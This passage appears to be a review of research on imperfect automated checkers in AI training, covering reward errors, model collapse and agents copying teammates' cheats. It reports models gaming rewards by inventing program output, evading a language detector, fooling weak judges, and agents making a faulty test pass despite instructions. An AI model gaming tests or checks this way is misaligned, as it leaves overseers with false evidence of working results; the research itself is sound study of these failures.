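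The Nemotron search uses a very strict checker and stops only when all 16 judgements of a proof give full marks. On 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted about 1% of the wrong ones and rejected 81% of the correct ones, measured against the jury's grades. The search's designers accepted this strictness because the search ends once a wrong proof is accepted. If a correct proof is rejected, it usually keeps a high average score, so the system can still revise it or submit it if nothing better turns up. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that a false rejection only causes a delay, and the same is often true when verdicts serve as rewards in training.

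### What wrong verdicts do to training

Some errors in the reward can do little damage to training. If a checker accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and its errors are otherwise random, correct answers earn a − b more reward on average. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the generator learns from a signal 80% as strong as a perfect checker's. If a − b is zero, the generator learns nothing from the reward, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. However, a Llama model in the same study collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

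Real checkers often make the same mistake repeatedly, and a generator can learn to exploit it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained small models with a perfect checker, then repeated the training with different faults added to the checker. The table gives the share of new sums that the models got right.

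| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common notation | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

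Before training, the models got 21% and 16% right.

Accepting near misses stopped progress early. After about 50 training steps, almost every answer was close enough to pass, so the answers in each group had the same reward and the models had nothing more to learn from. Rewarding answers that started with "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models learned to start with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but improving the arithmetic no longer raised their reward much.

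Rewarding "python" made the models much worse, because they began to write what looked like a program, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

The researchers tested many three-word phrases to find out what makes rewarding a phrase harmful. Rewarding a phrase did the most harm if it was common at the start and appeared mainly in answers that were worse than average. When the checker rewarded "reason step by", which is part of the instructions, the model ended up repeating the instructions and never answered. Rewarding "let me verify" did almost no damage because the phrase was rarer at the start and appeared mostly in worse answers, so the model dropped it.

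The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the models did after training. In one test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides. But the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

False rejections usually did less harm because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected a common notation, the models switched to another and kept learning, since correct answers still earned rewards and wrong ones didn't. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the program that detected the language. Both then got better at arithmetic.

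However, OLMo reached only 80% by the end of training when half of its correct answers were rejected at random. Longer training might have closed the gap, but a team with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't learn that subject however long it trains. The all-reject checkers in *VerifierBench* would have this effect if developers used them as rewards.

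Egashira and colleagues planted these faults in a simple task, but similar failures happen with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that tended to accept answers with generic openings. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its answers were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, a weak medical judge scored answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

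An occasional reliable check can prevent much of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth training step, models that would have stopped improving early kept learning, but more slowly. They needed a perfect check on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

These results also suggest a weakness in DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which can dismiss an invented objection but can't add one that every critique missed. It therefore protects against false rejections, usually the less dangerous error in training, but not against convincing proofs with flaws that the verifier never reports.

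### Repeated retraining on accepted data

In the other training route, a model learns only from outputs that pass the checker. Earlier research found that models often get worse when they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, a problem known as model collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically whether a checker can prevent this.

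It uses linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent with many variables, to data. In the simplest case, the true relation is y = θx plus random noise, and the model has to estimate the slope θ. The model first estimates θ from a few real data points, generates artificial points from that estimate, keeps those the checker accepts, and fits a new line to them. The cycle then repeats.

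The checker has its own idea of the slope, θc, and accepts a point if

|y − θc x| ≤ r|x| + σc

where r sets how strict the checker is and σc allows for noise. The checker never reveals θc. It only answers yes or no, but because it discards points far from its own line, the accepted points pull the next estimate towards θc.

In a single round, filtering reduces the random error that comes from having few real data points, but it also introduces a consistent error if θc is wrong. The new estimate is better when the reduction in random error is larger than the consistent error, which is likely if real data are scarce, the checker is fairly accurate and many points are accepted. With enough real data, the original estimate may already be better than any estimate made using the checker.

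Over many rounds, the estimate moves to θc, provided the number of accepted points keeps growing. Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from noise, the distance to θc shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Suppose the true slope is 2, the checker's slope is 2.1, the first estimate is 1.8, and each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.1. The estimate rises to 1.86, 1.91, 1.95, 1.98 and, after five rounds, almost exactly 2, but then continues towards 2.1. The error falls from 0.2 to nearly zero and then grows towards 0.1.

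The long-run result therefore depends on the checker's bias:

- With an unbiased checker, the estimate approaches the true value, though even unlimited artificial data can't get it there in one round.
- With a slightly biased checker, the estimate improves at first, then levels off or gets worse.
- With a strongly biased checker, the final estimate is worse than the original one.

A stricter checker gets the model to the same place faster. In this theory, raising the threshold can't correct the checker's bias.

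The researchers also tested the idea on images. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, had a checker keep the most realistic 10% of its output, and retrained it for 40 rounds. It reached 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a checker the images got much worse, and with weak checkers progress stopped early or reversed. The best checker was trained on the 60,000 real images, so the system gained indirectly from data that the generator never saw.

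A test with news summaries gave the same result. The checker compared each generated summary with one written by a person and kept the eighth that matched most closely. Retraining on these summaries improved the model over several rounds before it levelled off, while retraining on unfiltered summaries brought no real gain. In both tests the checker had information that the generator lacked.

Systems that learn only from their own judgement tend to do worse. For example, a model can treat its most common answer to a question as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help on small sets of questions, but that in large-scale training every reward of this kind in one study eventually led to collapse. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising, so the training curve alone would have looked like progress. In another study,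 correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

The theory doesn't apply directly to DeepSeekMath-V2, because its checker changes from round to round and proofs are much more complicated than straight lines. It still raises the question of where new information comes from once automatic labels replace experts. The meta-verifier retains what it learned from the experts' grades, which may be enough for several rounds. If the system ran for many more rounds, it would be sensible to have people occasionally label proofs that had passed every check.

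### Rejected work as an example to others

A rejection can also affect later behaviour without any training, if other agents see the rejected work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were told not to write special code to pass it, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Many agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected.

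The figures below are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

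The AI reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. In other experiments, where a program assigned the labels, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected.

It is harder to tell how many of the 59 cheated because of what they saw. That experiment had no matching group of agents with an empty record, and how often such agents cheated varied a lot with the instructions. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The experiments where only the label changed are therefore better evidence that a rejected cheat can still spread. Rejecting a cheat is still clearly better than accepting it, since nearly every agent cheated after a cheat was accepted.

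Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission to cheat. Also, any visible cheat, whatever its label, shows how to pass a test that honest code always fails, so rejecting a cheat doesn't stop it from serving as an example. The system in *Viva La Vida* had a related problem when it stored statements from refutations for later provers to use.

Early warnings helped more than labels. When nobody had labelled the cheat, a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A warning placed in the shared record instead, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

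The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the differences between models may depend on the task.

Most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat seems to disappear once the context is gone. Agents that had seen one cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

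The effect could last longer if a cheat entered permanent memory or training data, which Vaid leaves as an open problem. The experiments also didn't test the most obvious remedy, removing rejected code from the shared record. Until someone tests that, it seems safest to tell other agents that a test is faulty without showing them the code that exploited it.

### What is known about systems in use

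Most figures from deployed checkers cover a short period or a single point in time. Cloudflare's counts come from its reviewer's first month, and the code-review studies measure how often people act on comments. OpenAI reports fewer bug fixes after merging, which is closer to a measure of lasting reliability, but it gives no numbers.

A checker can also become less accurate over time without being changed. Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers on 300 real references from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fake ones. Language models were much less reliable on papers published after their training data ended, and eight of them wrongly flagged between 60% and 89% of the real references. A conference that used the same model every year would probably reject more and more genuine citations of recent work. The conference could detect this problem by testing the checker each year on new papers known to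 exist, and letting the checker search a current database should reduce it.

Evidence on training is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi found 46 studies that trained a model with an imperfect checker, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies on checkers for agents that use software tools to do long tasks, although companies increasingly use AI for such work.

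To find out whether checking makes a deployed system more reliable over time, a team would have to test the system for months on a set of tasks kept out of training and have people grade the results. It would need to test the generator with and without the checker. Otherwise, improvements in the generator could hide a checker that is getting worse, and a stricter checker could make the generator look better than it is. The team would also have to record how many correct answers the checker rejects, because a system can appear more reliable each month by answering fewer questions.
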